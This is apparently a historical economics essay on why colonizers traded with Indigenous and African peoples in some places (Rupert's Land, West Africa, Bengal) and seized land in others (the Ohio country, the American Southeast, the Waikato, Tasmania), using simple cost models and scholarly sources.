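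Competition between buyers made the hunters richer, but it also encouraged them to use up the beaver that made their skill valuable to Europeans. Fort Albany took in nearly 23,000 beaver pelts a year in 1748 and 1749, but only 3,600 in 1770. Carlos and Lewis's simulations suggest that beaver numbers fell to about half the level that would have supported the largest sustainable harvest. Custom allowed anyone in need to kill beaver for food on another family's territory, so a hunter who spared an animal could not count on finding it later.

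### Why the company kept farmers out

Farmers threatened the fur trade because they cleared the woods where the animals lived and could compete with traders for the Indians' furs. According to Encyclopedia Arctica's *George Simpson*, farming settlements and the fur trade could not coexist in the same area. When Lord Selkirk, a Scottish nobleman, proposed a farming colony on the Red River in present-day Manitoba, traders from the rival North West Company hurriedly bought Hudson's Bay Company stock to oppose him. They bought less than £2,500 worth, and the colony went ahead.

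The company allowed settlers at Red River but tried to keep them out of the fur trade. It gave them 1,000-year leases at a token rent, on condition that they did not trade in furs or distil spirits, kept the peace, repaired the roads and got the company's consent before selling their land. Sir George Simpson, who governed the company's territories, told a parliamentary committee in 1857 that it had rigidly enforced only the ban on fur trading, as Electric Scotland reports.

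A clergyman gave the same committee a copy of rules that the colony's council had made in the 1840s. Settlers who did not deal in furs could import some goods duty-free, while most other imports from Britain were taxed at 20%. The council also resolved to buy furs only from the hunters, which cut out middlemen. These rules protected the company's monopoly more directly than they protected hunting grounds. The hunters benefited from a policy that kept most farmers out, but the company had also designed it to stop other buyers from trading with them.

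Henry Labouchere, the colonial secretary, had asked the House of Commons to set up the inquiry. According to Hansard, he said that most of the territory was suited only to hunting and fishing, but that large districts were fit for more. The company's witnesses were more pessimistic about the soil. Critics noticed that Simpson had described it much more favourably in a travel book of 1847, before he had to defend the company's monopoly in Parliament. His testimony is therefore better evidence of the company's wishes than of the soil's quality. The committee recommended giving Canada the districts that farmers were likely to want, and leaving the company in control of trade where settlement was unlikely.

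Conditions had changed since 1838, when the company easily renewed its licence to trade beyond Rupert's Land. Electric Canadian's *MacKenzie, Selkirk, Simpson* describes great unrest at Red River in the years that followed. Trappers to the south were competing for furs, and American settlers were crowding into Minnesota, just across the border. Britain and Canada feared that these settlers would soon occupy the prairie and that the United States would annex it. Canadians also wanted farmland of their own.

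In 1869–70 the company surrendered Rupert's Land to the Crown, which transferred it to Canada. Canada paid the company £300,000, and the company kept the land around its posts and the right to claim one-twentieth of the fertile belt, the part of the prairie best suited to farming. The company now stood to gain from settlement instead of losing by it, because new farmers would raise the value of the land it had kept.

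The peoples who lived there were not parties to the sale. The Métis of Red River, people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, resisted the transfer and won the creation of the province of Manitoba. Canada began making treaties with First Nations on the prairies in 1871, after it had paid the company for the territory.

### The Ohio country after 1763

The British government had considered a similar choice a century earlier. At the end of the Seven Years' War in 1763, Britain gained France's claims to the country between the Appalachians and the Mississippi. That October, George III reserved the land west of the mountains for the Indians "for the present". He forbade colonists to settle there without permission and ordered those already there to leave. Only the Crown could buy Indian land, at a public meeting with its owners. The King also opened the Indian trade to any subject who took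 out a licence.

In 1768 the Six Nations, an Iroquois confederacy, sold the Crown a large tract south of the Ohio River. A group of investors that included Benjamin Franklin then asked for part of it to found a colony. The Board of Trade, which advised the government on colonial affairs, opposed the grant in April 1772. A London bookseller printed the Board's *Report of the Lords Commissioners for Trade and Plantations* with the petitioners' reply. The American Philosophical Society's catalogue lists Wharton and Franklin as authors, but another library credits the reply to Franklin alone.

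The Board judged colonies by what they did for British commerce. In its view, settlements near the sea paid for British manufactures with fish, timber and naval stores. Settlers far inland would have little to send back, so they would start making their own goods and might in time become independent. The Board repeated an opinion from 1768 that the fur trade depended entirely on the Indians being "undisturbed in the possession" of their hunting grounds, and that colonising would always damage it. It also pointed out that the Crown had promised the Six Nations and the Cherokees that nobody would settle beyond an agreed boundary, and much of the proposed colony lay beyond that boundary.

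The Board's report included a letter from the British commander in North America that made the clearest case for trade. He wrote that Indians wanted British manufactures as much as the British wanted furs. They had given up the bow and could no longer hunt or fight without guns, powder and lead, so they would protect the traders for their own sake. Britain could have all the commerce the interior offered without paying for forts or settlements. Taking Indian land, he argued, was the surest way to start a war, and the fur trade would shrink if Britain drove the Indians from their forests.

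He mentioned justice and humanity but based his argument on Britain's interest. The Board's argument therefore protected the Indians only as long as settlement seemed to be against that interest, and the Board's 1768 opinion had already allowed for colonists to spread gradually inland.

The petitioners replied that settlement would be a much better bargain. They asked why industrious English farmers would be unable to afford British cloth and ironware if "poor Indians" who had only the proceeds of hunting could. The farmers could grow hemp, which the navy needed for rope and which Britain bought from Russia. The number of ships sailing to Russia for hemp each year had doubled, from about 250 in the 1720s to 500 in the 1760s. The petitioners also disputed the claim that the Ohio was out of reach, since goods had to travel only 40 miles overland between its waters and the Potomac. They promised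 to cover the cost of governing the colony, and to pay as much for part of the 1768 purchase as the Crown had paid for all of it.

Both sides calculated Britain's gain, but neither considered what the land was worth to the people who hunted on it. The petitioners' stronger argument, which held whatever the price of hemp, was that at least 30,000 British subjects had already settled beyond the mountains. Soldiers had tried to remove some of them in 1766, but they came back in greater numbers. Pennsylvania had made remaining on Indian land a capital offence, but that failed too. Even if the fur trade was worth more to Britain than farms, the settlers would not share in its profits, so they had no reason to stay away for its sake.

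The petitioners quoted a speech by Delaware, Munsee and Mohican chiefs as evidence that the Indians approved of a colony. The chiefs had complained that settlers were quarrelling over land, burning one another's houses and killing Indians, and that the settlers might soon cross the Ohio and drive the Indians from their villages. They wanted the British to govern these settlers, which does not show that they wanted a new colony that would attract more.

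The government sided with the petitioners later in 1772, but it had still not established the colony when the American Revolution began.

### Forts that paid rent

On the coast of West Africa, Europeans kept trading for much longer. The Portuguese built a fort at Elmina, in present-day Ghana, in 1482, and other nations later built their own. The forts stored goods and protected them from European rivals, but their guns gave Europeans little control beyond the shore. The traders paid African rulers for the right to stay. The Dutch, who captured Elmina in 1637, later made regular gold payments to the rulers of Asante, a powerful inland kingdom. The Asante treated these payments as recognition of their claim to Elmina, while the Dutch preferred to call them a gift or a salary.

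Paying was cheaper than trying to conquer the interior, partly because newcomers died so quickly. Philip Curtin's *The White Man's Grave* (1961) estimates that 300 to 700 of every 1,000 Europeans who arrived on the coast in the late eighteenth century died within a year. Malaria and yellow fever were the main causes. Most African adults had survived malaria as children and kept partial immunity through constant reinfection.

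Settlement was even less practical. In 1792, 269 colonists left England to settle Bulama, an island off present-day Guinea-Bissau. By the end of the following year, all but nine had died or deserted. From 1819 to 1836, the annual death rate on the coast was 483 per thousand for enlisted European soldiers and 209 per thousand for officers.

### Buying captives

Disease did not stop Europeans from buying people. Ships carried roughly 12.5 million captives away from Africa between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries. European crews sometimes kidnapped people, but they usually bought captives from African rulers and merchants, who had obtained them through war, raids, kidnapping, debt or criminal punishment. *Determinants of Slave and Crew Mortality in the Atlantic Slave Trade* gives annual death rates in the late 1700s of 230 per thousand for crews and 83 for captives. Crews died mostly of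 fevers and captives mostly of intestinal diseases.

The ruler and the captain could each refuse the other's offer, so their exchange looks like textbook voluntary trade. Suppose a raid costs the ruler 10 for each captive, the captain pays him 25, and the captain makes a profit of 15 after selling the captive in the Americas. Each trader gains 15, but the ruler's gain comes from taking the captive, even though he collects it through trade. The calculation does not count the captive's loss of his freedom, his home and perhaps his life, because he is what they are trading.

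The captain's offer can also cause the raid. If a captive's work at home is worth only 5 to the ruler, a raid that costs 10 is not worthwhile. It becomes profitable when a captain arrives who will pay 25. The ruler's ability to defend himself does not help his weaker neighbours, and it helps explain why Europeans bought captives from him instead of attacking him.

A similar pattern appears in the history of the Ohio country. The petitioners of 1772 quoted a colonial history saying that around 1664 the English supplied guns and ammunition to the Five Nations, later the Six Nations. The Five Nations then conquered peoples as far away as the Mississippi, including the Shawnees, who had lived south of the Ohio. The petitioners treated this conquest as proof that the Six Nations owned the land they sold to the Crown in 1768. British buyers had paid a willing seller, but the Shawnees had not agreed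 to the sale.

In the 1830s the British reformer Thomas Fowell Buxton proposed to end the slave trade by making people more valuable in Africa. Curtin explains that Buxton wanted Africans to grow tropical crops for export, so that their rulers would keep workers instead of selling them. His plan led to an expedition up the River Niger in 1841, and 35% of the Europeans on it died in Africa.

### Quinine, guns and the cost of conquest

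T. R. H. Thomson, one of the doctors on the disastrous expedition, found that quinine, a drug made from cinchona bark, gave the best protection against malaria when he took it every day in larger doses than usual. By 1848 the army's medical department was recommending regular quinine to governors in West Africa. Doctors were also giving up treatments that had probably killed many patients. At the start of a fever, they had routinely drained 20 to 50 of the body's about 180 ounces of blood, then given large doses of mercury. In 1854 another expedition travelled farther up the Niger and its tributary the Benue than any Europeans before it, and all its members survived.

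Death rates in the navy's West African squadron fell from 58 per thousand a year in 1840–42 to 27 in 1846–48. On land, officials in the Gold Coast died at a rate of 76 per thousand between 1881 and 1897, and those in Lagos at 53. The earlier rate for officers was 209, about three or four times as high. Officers are a better comparison for these officials than the enlisted soldiers of the 1820s, who lived in worse conditions and would make the improvement look larger than it was.

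Quinine made conquest easier but does not explain its timing. Europeans on the coast were using it by 1850, but Britain and France conquered most of the West African interior only in the 1880s and 1890s. Britain could also recruit African soldiers, who were much less likely to die of fever. In Sierra Leone between 1819 and 1836, fevers killed about 410 of every 1,000 white soldiers a year, but only 2.5 of every 1,000 African soldiers.

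Weapons changed later than medicine did. European armies adopted breech-loading rifles from the 1860s and the Maxim machine gun in the late 1880s, while most West African soldiers still used muskets. In 1897 the Royal Niger Company defeated the much larger army of Nupe, in present-day Nigeria, with about 500 African soldiers, some thirty Europeans, Maxim guns and artillery. The company had grown rich by buying palm oil, but it turned to conquest when conquest became easy enough, as the East India Company had in Bengal.

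Rivalry among Europeans gave them another reason not to delay annexing a trading partner's land. A British merchant who had been content to trade with an independent ruler could lose that trade if France annexed the ruler's land and taxed or excluded foreigners. Around Hudson Bay, rivalry had instead led buyers to compete for furs, which raised prices.

### How long the protection lasted

The payments for Elmina ended in war. The Dutch transferred the fort to Britain in 1872, and the Asante invaded the following year, partly to defend their claim to it. A British army marched inland and burned the Asante capital, Kumasi, in 1874. Distance, disease and African armies had kept Europeans close to the shore for almost four centuries, but they were much less of a barrier after 1880.

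The Crown bought land along the Ohio beyond the 1763 boundary only five years after setting it, and settlers had begun crossing the boundary even sooner. Officials who wanted to preserve the fur trade could not make British subjects keep the promises made to the Indians.

In Rupert's Land, the fur trade helped to keep most settlers out for two hundred years. Farmers occupied much of the southern prairie within a few decades of the company's sale of the territory, but few moved into the colder forests to the north, where the company went on buying furs from Indigenous trappers well into the twentieth century. The company had held both regions under one charter and given them up in one sale, so the contrast suggests that settlement depended on the land's value for farming. Prairie hunters were as skilled in 1870 as before, but Canada now wanted their land for farming, which did not require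 them.

West African farmers kept more of their land than the peoples of the prairie did, even after conquest. Few Europeans wanted to settle in the Gold Coast or Nigeria, and merchants still needed the palm oil, groundnuts and cocoa that Africans produced. Most farmers there stayed on their land, but African rulers could no longer charge Europeans rent or expel them.

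## Where land came to be worth more than trade with its owners

Few farmers wanted the northern forests of Rupert's Land or the fever coast of West Africa, but many wanted the cotton land of the American Southeast, the wheat land of the Waikato in New Zealand and the grasslands of Tasmania. The peoples living in those last three places lost most of their land within a few decades, even though those in the Southeast and the Waikato were farmers and traders themselves.

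A rise in the price of a crop can make seizing land more profitable than trading with its owners. In the earlier example, newcomers with a discount rate of 10% gained 50 by trading. Seizing the land would have gained them only 40, because the land was worth 120 and conquest would cost 80. Suppose the crop's price rises by a quarter. The owners grow it too, so the newcomers' gains from trade and from farming both rise by a quarter. Trade is now worth 62.5, but the land is worth 150, or 70 after paying for the conquest. The newcomers now do better by attacking, even though trade has become more profitable, because the cost of conquest has not risen.

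A decline in trade can have the same effect. If the newcomers start to grow what they used to buy and their gain from trade falls from 5 a year to 3, trade is worth only 30. Seizing the land is still worth 40, so they would attack even though the land is no more valuable than before.

Both calculations assume that the newcomers, unlike the fur traders on Hudson Bay, do not need the owners' labour, because they bring families, convicts or enslaved people to do the work.

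### Cotton in the American Southeast

At the end of the 1820s the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole nations still held millions of acres in the south-eastern United States. *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy*, by Carlos, Feir and Redish, cites a study of an 1835 census which found that the Cherokees produced more than they needed to live on. Some Cherokees owned slaves, as white planters did. Supporters of removal described Indians as impoverished drunks who would soon die out. Claudio Saunt answers them in *Unworthy Republic*, his history of the deportations, with examples of communities closely tied to the regional economy, according to Publishers Weekly's review.

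Their land was also very good for cotton, which Manchester mill owners wanted and which enslaved workers could grow for white planters. Saunt's article *Financing Dispossession* (2019) describes a region that changed from Indigenous farms to slave labour camps and then dominated the world's cotton production for five decades. Prospectors also found gold on Cherokee land in Georgia.

Gray and Jenkins (2023) explain that the demand for removal came mainly from southern landowners and politicians, above all from Georgia. In an interview, Lee and Saunt discuss how three southern senators planned over the winter of 1826–27 for the states to use their own laws to make life impossible for the Indians within their borders. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to offer land west of the Mississippi in exchange for land in the existing states. The House approved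 it by only five votes.

The Cherokees sued Georgia. In 1831 the Supreme Court called them a "domestic dependent nation" and declined to hear the case. A year later it ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but President Andrew Jackson's government did not enforce the ruling. In 1835 a small group of Cherokees signed a treaty that gave up the nation's land in the East. Carlos and colleagues consider the treaty invalid under both Cherokee and American law. The Army nevertheless enforced it, marching the Cherokees to what is now Oklahoma on the journey known as the Trail of Tears.

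Investors had an interest in removal long before the Army arrived. In 1810 the Supreme Court recognised Georgia's right to sell a future claim to land that the Indians had not ceded. Anyone who bought such a claim could profit only if the Indians left. In the 1830s, treaties with the Choctaws and Creeks gave some families individual plots, which speculators set out to acquire. One speculator, Eli Shorter, used debt, intimidation and identity theft to take land from Creek families.

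Much of the money came from outside the South. Wall Street financiers set up joint-stock companies to buy Native land, including the New York and Mississippi Land Company. Other investors from the Northeast and abroad bought bonds. Saunt thinks removal would have gone very differently without the financiers' capital, though he does not regard them as its architects. Federal troops also helped the financiers by fighting the Creeks and Seminoles when they resisted.

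Even the money the government paid for land could end up serving settlers. Federal officials held much of it in trust funds instead of handing it over. They invested these funds in securities that states issued to pay for roads, canals and railways (Connolly 2018).

### The accounts of removal

Congress originally set aside $500,000 for removal. *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of Saunt's book, gives his estimate that the government spent about $75 million. It deported about 80,000 people, so it spent more than $900 on each, at a time when a farm labourer in Massachusetts might earn a dollar a day. According to an exhibition text that Bunk reproduces, removal took up a fifth of the federal budget in both 1837 and 1838, and the overrun was more than 40 times the original estimate. Saunt's figures imply 150 times, so the two probably count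 different costs.

Very little of this money was spent on keeping the deported people alive. In an excerpt from his book, Saunt describes an officer who requested $35 to cover medicine for people sick on the road, and a clerk who rejected the claim as irregular. The Atlantic's review of the book puts the toll at more than 25,000 Native deaths.

The government also earned money from land sales. Its yearly receipts rose from $1.5 million in 1829 to $14.8 million in 1835, according to Money Talks News' *How America Got Debt-Free in 1834*. At the 1835 rate, about five years of sales would have covered the $75 million. But these receipts came from the whole country, including northern land and land that Indians had ceded before 1830, and sales slumped after a financial panic in 1837. The receipts are evidence of a land boom, but they can't establish whether the Treasury made a profit on removal.

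The economists Matthew Gregg and David Wishart estimate that removing the Cherokees cost about $9.24 million in 1838 dollars, including the property the Cherokees lost and the expense of starting new farms on poorer land. American taxpayers bore some 40% of this, or about $3.7 million, and the Cherokees bore the remaining $5.5 million or so. A government that compared the value of the land with only its own expenses would therefore have left out more than half the cost.

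### What the United States paid for land

The government needed land for the people it deported, and it obtained much of it from the Quapaws and Osages in treaties of 1818 and 1825. Both nations lived within the Louisiana Purchase, the territory west of the Mississippi that the United States bought from France in 1803. The historian Robert Lee explains in *Accounting for Conquest* (2017) that France owned very little of this territory and that it sold the United States an exclusive right to acquire the land from the Indians, by treaty or by war.

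Felix Cohen, the legal scholar who defended the government's record in 1947, claimed that the Indians had received more than twenty times as much for the territory as France did. Many later scholars repeated his figure of $300 million. Lee found no method behind it, and Cohen had told a congressional committee in 1945 that he had never tried to calculate the total. Lee calculated it from audits the government had compiled to defend itself against Indian lawsuits. He identified 222 land cessions between 1804 and 1970 and added up what the government had paid for them by 2012.

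| Payment | Total | Cents per acre |
|---|---|---|
| To France | $15 million | 2.9 |
| To Indian nations, under the original agreements | $188 million | 31.3 on average, 3.4 at the median |
| To Indian nations, in later awards and settlements | more than $2.4 billion | |

The total of about $2.6 billion mixes dollars from two centuries and makes the government look more generous than it was. Settlements since 1992 make up a large part of the total but cover only about 1% of the land. The median of 3.4 cents better represents a typical agreement than the average of 31.3 cents.

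The first cession shows how far the price could fall below the land's value. In 1804 a delegation of Sac and Fox Indians came to St. Louis to prevent reprisals for the killing of three squatters. William Henry Harrison pressed them to sign away 3.6 million acres for goods worth $2,234.50 and a further $1,000 a year. In 1973 a federal commission put this payment at half a cent an acre, and the 1804 value of the ceded land west of the Mississippi at 60 cents an acre. Any valuation made 169 years later is uncertain, but the price would have been fair only if this one was more than a hundred times too high.

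The commission ordered the government to pay the $1,969,585 difference for the western land, without interest. At a discount rate of 5%, a promise in 1804 to pay that sum in 1973 would have been worth about $520. *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017), Lee's shorter account in Slate, calculates that interest at the rate the government allowed in a 1992 settlement would have raised the award to more than $51 billion.

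In 1874, the U.S. government seized more than 12 million acres in Montana from the Blackfeet and three other peoples without paying anything. A court valued the land at $6.1 million in 1935, then deducted nearly 90% for money the government had spent on the plaintiffs, including the cost of sending their children to boarding schools. The Sioux refused an award of almost $106 million for the Black Hills in 1980 because they wanted the land back.

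### Settlers next door

A landowner with secure title can expect to gain when settlers arrive nearby, because they bid up the price of her land. Carlos and colleagues found that Indian nations instead lost their land sooner when settlers arrived nearby. They studied 1,855 present-day counties where land first passed to the United States between 1790 and 1871. Even a sparse settler population in a neighbouring county made a transfer more likely in the following decade, after controlling for the number of settlers in the county itself. Carlos and colleagues also cite the political scientist Arthur Spirling's analysis of almost 600 treaties and other agreements, whose language became harsher toward the Indians over the century.

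Settlers may have gathered where the soil was best, so these figures cannot separate the effect of settler pressure from that of good land. Michigan offers a more direct comparison with Georgia. In the 1830s officials encouraged Michigan's Indian communities to move west, but only 651 of about 8,000 people went. By 1850 some 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money from earlier cessions. Carlos and colleagues think they were able to stay because Michigan's soil and climate made their land less attractive than Georgia's.

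Gold had much the same effect as cotton. In treaties negotiated in 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost all the land without compensation. Senator John Weller of California explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals. He argued that the whole Army could not keep miners out once digging there became more profitable than digging elsewhere.

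### Wheat and war in the Waikato

Auckland, which the British founded in 1840, depended heavily on Māori growers for food in its early years. William Swainson, the colony's attorney-general, reported that 1,792 canoes entered the town's harbour in a single year in the early 1850s. They brought 200 tons of potatoes, 1,300 pigs, 45 tons of fish and 1,200 tons of firewood, as well as maize, onions and peaches.

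South of the town lay the Waikato, a fertile river basin whose people sent wheat and flour north by canoe. Māori communities in the province of Auckland built more than thirty water-powered flour mills, and several owned coastal ships. After 1851 a gold rush in the Australian colony of Victoria pushed up food prices, and merchants shipped Māori wheat and flour across the Tasman Sea. According to Swainson, about 8,000 Māori in the districts east and south of the Waikato had some 3,000 acres of wheat, 3,000 of potatoes and 2,000 of maize in 1857, and they owned 43 coastal vessels.

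The trade was already declining by then. Australian farmers had recovered from the gold rush, and in 1856 the price of wheat fell by half or more. Hazel Petrie's history of Māori enterprise, *Chiefs of Industry* (2006), describes communities that had invested heavily in mills and ships and were left with debts. Māori growers still sold food in Auckland, though less of it, and British soldiers who reached the village of Rangiaowhia in 1864 found orchards and wheat fields. But Auckland could now buy much of its food from settlers' farms or Australia.

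Meanwhile, demand for land was growing. By the end of 1858 New Zealand had about 59,000 settlers and 56,000 Māori. That year a group of tribes made Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, a Waikato chief, the first Māori King, partly to stop further land sales. Settlers could therefore no longer count on buying farms in the Waikato.

In July 1863 the governor, George Grey, sent troops across the stream that marked the northern edge of the King's territory. Britain eventually had about 12,000 soldiers in New Zealand, while the Māori defenders rarely had more than 2,000 in the field at once. By April 1864 the British controlled most of the basin. The colonial government confiscated about 1.2 million acres, including land that belonged to people who had not fought, and later returned about a quarter of it. Militiamen who had enlisted on the promise of land received farms there.

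Historians disagree about the cause of the war. Keith Sinclair emphasised the settlers' demand for land, while James Belich emphasised Britain's wish to rule in fact as well as in name. A rival king so close to the colony's capital would have troubled Grey even if the soil had been poor. Still, ministers were already planning to settle soldiers on confiscated land when the invasion began, and a dispute over authority alone would not have required taking so many farms. In 1995 the New Zealand government apologised for the invasion and the confiscation, and agreed to a settlement worth NZ$170 million.

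### Sheep in Tasmania

In Tasmania the settlers had even less trade to lose. The British arrived in 1803, and by the 1820s they were taking over the island's eastern grasslands to produce wool. The colony grew from about 2,000 people in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, and it had 200,000 sheep. Convicts supplied much of the labour. The grasslands were also the hunting grounds of several Aboriginal nations, whose people had nothing to sell that could compete with wool.

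On the north-east coast, sealers traded dogs, flour and tea for kangaroo skins and for the labour of Aboriginal women, who were skilled at catching seals. Clans arranged some of these partnerships, but sealers also kidnapped women. The trade was too small to give the sheep farmers inland any reason for restraint.

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights* treats Tasmania as the most plausible example of a rational decision to take everything a people had. Assadi writes that the Tasmanians had lost almost all their technology after the sea cut them off about 12,000 years ago, and resembled people from half a million years ago. Assadi also writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

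Tasmanians made stone tools, baskets and bark canoes, and burned grassland to attract game, though the archaeologist Rhys Jones argued that they gave up bone tools and stopped eating fish several thousand years ago. Assadi acknowledges the dispute over whether they could make fire. The botanist Beth Gott and the historian Rebe Taylor have both shown that the evidence they could not is weak. The comparison with people who lived half a million years ago is wrong, since that was before modern humans existed.

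The Tasmanians could also fight a war. In the Black War of 1824 to 1831, they killed more than 200 colonists. The historian Nicholas Clements describes how they attacked isolated huts by day, while colonists attacked Aboriginal camps at night, when fires showed where the camps were. In 1830 Governor George Arthur sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. Over several weeks, the men captured two people.

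Negotiation then succeeded where the line of men had failed. George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur employed as an envoy, travelled through the island with Aboriginal guides who spoke to the remaining groups. In 1831 he promised Mannalargenna, a leader from the north-east, that his people could stay in their own country if the attacks stopped. At the end of that year Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, who led the surviving fighters of two nations, agreed to go with Robinson to Hobart to meet the governor. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the Aboriginal leaders believed they had made a treaty.

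The government instead sent them and most of the other survivors to Flinders Island, where disease killed the majority. Arthur later regretted that the colony had made no treaty when it began. Descendants of the Aboriginal Tasmanians, many from the families of the sealers and Aboriginal women, still live in Tasmania, though Assadi writes that the Tasmanians gradually died out.

The settlers therefore had leaders to negotiate with and good reason to do so, because they were losing lives and money in the war. But they got the land with smaller losses than in fighting by making a promise they did not intend to keep, and after the exile nobody could make them honour it.

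### Did removal serve the United States?

Assadi also argues that expelling the Cherokees was a mistake from the American point of view. Thomas Jefferson had encouraged Indians to give up hunting and adopt modern farming. As farmers they would need much less land, so the government could acquire most of it without harming them. Assadi thinks this policy worked well for the Cherokees until Jackson abandoned it, partly out of racism and partly because the government could not keep white settlers off Cherokee land. Other nations then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

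Considerable evidence supports this view. The $75 million bill alone suggests that removal was a poor bargain. In a 1792 letter, Jefferson, then Secretary of State, wrote that he expected an Indian war to cost taxpayers a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth. He thought it cheaper and more just to send soldiers against the intruders. Saunt argues that the mass expulsion was avoidable, and most scholars agree, according to The Atlantic's review.

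Jefferson's trade policy was also a way of acquiring land. *As Long As Grass Grows Or Water Runs* quotes his two recommendations to Congress, to encourage Indians to abandon hunting and to set up more trading houses among them. In a private 1803 letter to Harrison, he added that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it off.

By 1830 this method had stopped working with the Cherokees. They had ceded large tracts in 1817 and 1819 and then refused to sell more. They had become the settled farmers Jefferson wanted and needed the land they still had, so Jackson could not go on buying their spare hunting grounds. He could leave them where they were, offer enough for their farms that they would agree to go, or force them out.

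Assadi's point about policing also makes Jefferson's policy look less cheap. The University of Texas at Austin's *Indian Removal* suggests that the government probably lacked the means to protect the eastern nations even if it had wanted to. If so, the comparison should include the cost of guarding their borders. But lack of means is only a partial excuse, because the same government found enough soldiers to round up the Cherokees and to fight the Seminoles for seven years. It could have sent some of those soldiers against squatters, but the squatters, unlike the Cherokees, could vote.

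The effect of broken treaties on later wars is harder to judge. Distrust may well have led some nations to fight when they would otherwise have negotiated, and continued promise-breaking in the West gave them more reasons for distrust. But distrust did not stop the United States from acquiring land. By Lee's figures, Indian nations had ceded more than half of the land in his study by the outbreak of the Civil War, and nearly 77% by 1871. If distrust had greatly strengthened their position, they should have been able to get better terms, yet Spirling found that the terms grew worse.

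The strongest reply is that the people who wanted removal did not pay for most of it. Suppose planters and speculators pay a tenth of the taxes and gain 40 from an expulsion that costs the government 75. They come out 32.5 ahead, while the other taxpayers lose 67.5. Removal can therefore lose money for the country as a whole and still be very profitable for the people who campaign for it. Some northern politicians also supported it, partly because they had interests in canals and railways.

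It is still uncertain whether the country as a whole gained. Cotton made up more than half of American exports in many of the years before the Civil War, and much of it grew on land that had belonged to the deported nations. But Indian owners could have grown cotton themselves or rented out their fields. In a 2021 working paper, Carlos and colleagues ask whether secure Indian property rights would have reduced the land available to settlers or simply led to more leasing. The wealth from this cotton also came from slavery, which led to the Civil War, so the outcome looks much worse in 1865 than in 1850. Assadi may be right that the United States would have done better to keep its treaties. But Georgia's planters would not have done better, and the Cherokees had to live under Georgia's laws.

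## Taking output instead of land: tribute, taxes and forced labour

Georgia's planters did not need the Cherokees' labour because they had enslaved people to work the land. A conqueror without such a workforce may gain more by leaving people where they are and taking part of what they produce. Most large empires supported themselves mainly in this way, through taxes, rents, quotas or compulsory labour.

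### The bandit who settles down

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, explained why a robber might come to govern the people he robs. He began thinking about this while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords ruled much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily but also hunted down bandits, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits.

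A roving bandit takes whatever he finds and moves on, so people who expect him have little reason to produce anything worth stealing. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and expects to keep it, can collect more in the long run by taking only a share, because his victims go on working when they can keep the rest. He also gains by stopping other thieves and by forbidding anyone to kill or maim his taxpayers.

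A simple formula shows how large a share he will take. Suppose people produce 100 when nobody taxes them, and produce less as the tax rate $t$ rises, so that output is $100(1-t)$. The ruler's revenue is then

$$R = 100t(1-t)$$

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler takes | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |

Revenue peaks at 25, when the tax rate is one half. A ruler who took 80% would collect no more than one who took 20%, because his subjects would have almost stopped working. At a rate of one half, he receives half of any extra output, so he will pay for a canal or a road as long as each 1 he spends adds at least 2 to what people produce.

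Olson compares this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf. But the ruler behaves like a rancher only while he expects to stay. If he cares only about the coming year, he gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would bring in that year, such as a farmer's plough ox. Olson adds that an autocrat's promises never bind him fully, because nobody in his territory can enforce them.

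### What the empty land would yield

Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to subjugate one another because a captive produced too little beyond his own subsistence to justify guarding him. He does not consider a ruler who wants the land and would rather replace or remove the people living on it.

Suppose the ruler could get 30 a year from the land if he removed its people, after paying for new workers or herders. The most he can collect from the current people in tax is 25, so he gains 5 a year by replacing them. The land becomes less productive, since it yielded 50 with its people on it, but he ignores the 25 that they kept for themselves.

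Removing people costs something too. If the emptied land yields $N$ a year, the best tax yields $R$, removal costs $C$ once, and the discount rate is $r$, the ruler gains by removal when

$$N - R > rC$$

With the figures above and a discount rate of 5%, he will do it if it costs less than 100.

The amount people need to survive also limits what a ruler can take. If they produce 80 and must keep 64 to stay alive, he cannot tax them at more than 20% for long, so he collects only 16. He would then gain more by emptying the land if it would yield him 20 without them. Tribute therefore best protects people who produce far more than they need to live on, and whose work nobody else could do as cheaply.

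### Bengal pays for its own exports

The people of Bengal met both conditions. They grew rice, spun silk and wove cotton cloth that sold all over the world, and Britain had nobody to send in their place. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the East India Company, which held England's monopoly on trade with Asia, was one of their customers. K. N. Chaudhuri's study of its accounts, *The Trading World of Asia and the English East India Company* (1978), found that silver and gold usually made up at least three-quarters of what the Company shipped to Asia, because Asians wanted few European goods.

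The Company defeated Bengal's ruler in battle in 1757 and soon stopped sending silver there. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, who was too weak to refuse, granted the Company the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Robert Clive, its governor, sent the directors his forecast that September.

| | Million rupees a year |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 25.0 |
| Civil and military costs | 6.0 |
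| Allowance to the nawab, Bengal's nominal ruler | 4.2 |
| Tribute to the emperor | 2.6 |
| Left for the Company | 12.2 |

Clive valued the remainder at £1,650,900. He expected it to pay for everything the Company bought in Bengal and to supply the silver needed to buy tea in China.

A weaver still received rupees for his cloth, but a tax collector had taken those rupees from other Bengalis. Ships still carried textiles out of Calcutta, but Bengal as a whole received almost nothing for them. Harry Verelst, a later governor, put Bengal's total exports from 1766 to 1768 at £6,311,250 and its imports at £624,375. In 1783, a parliamentary committee report written largely by Edmund Burke concluded that at least £1 million of goods a year had gone to Europe in this way without payment.

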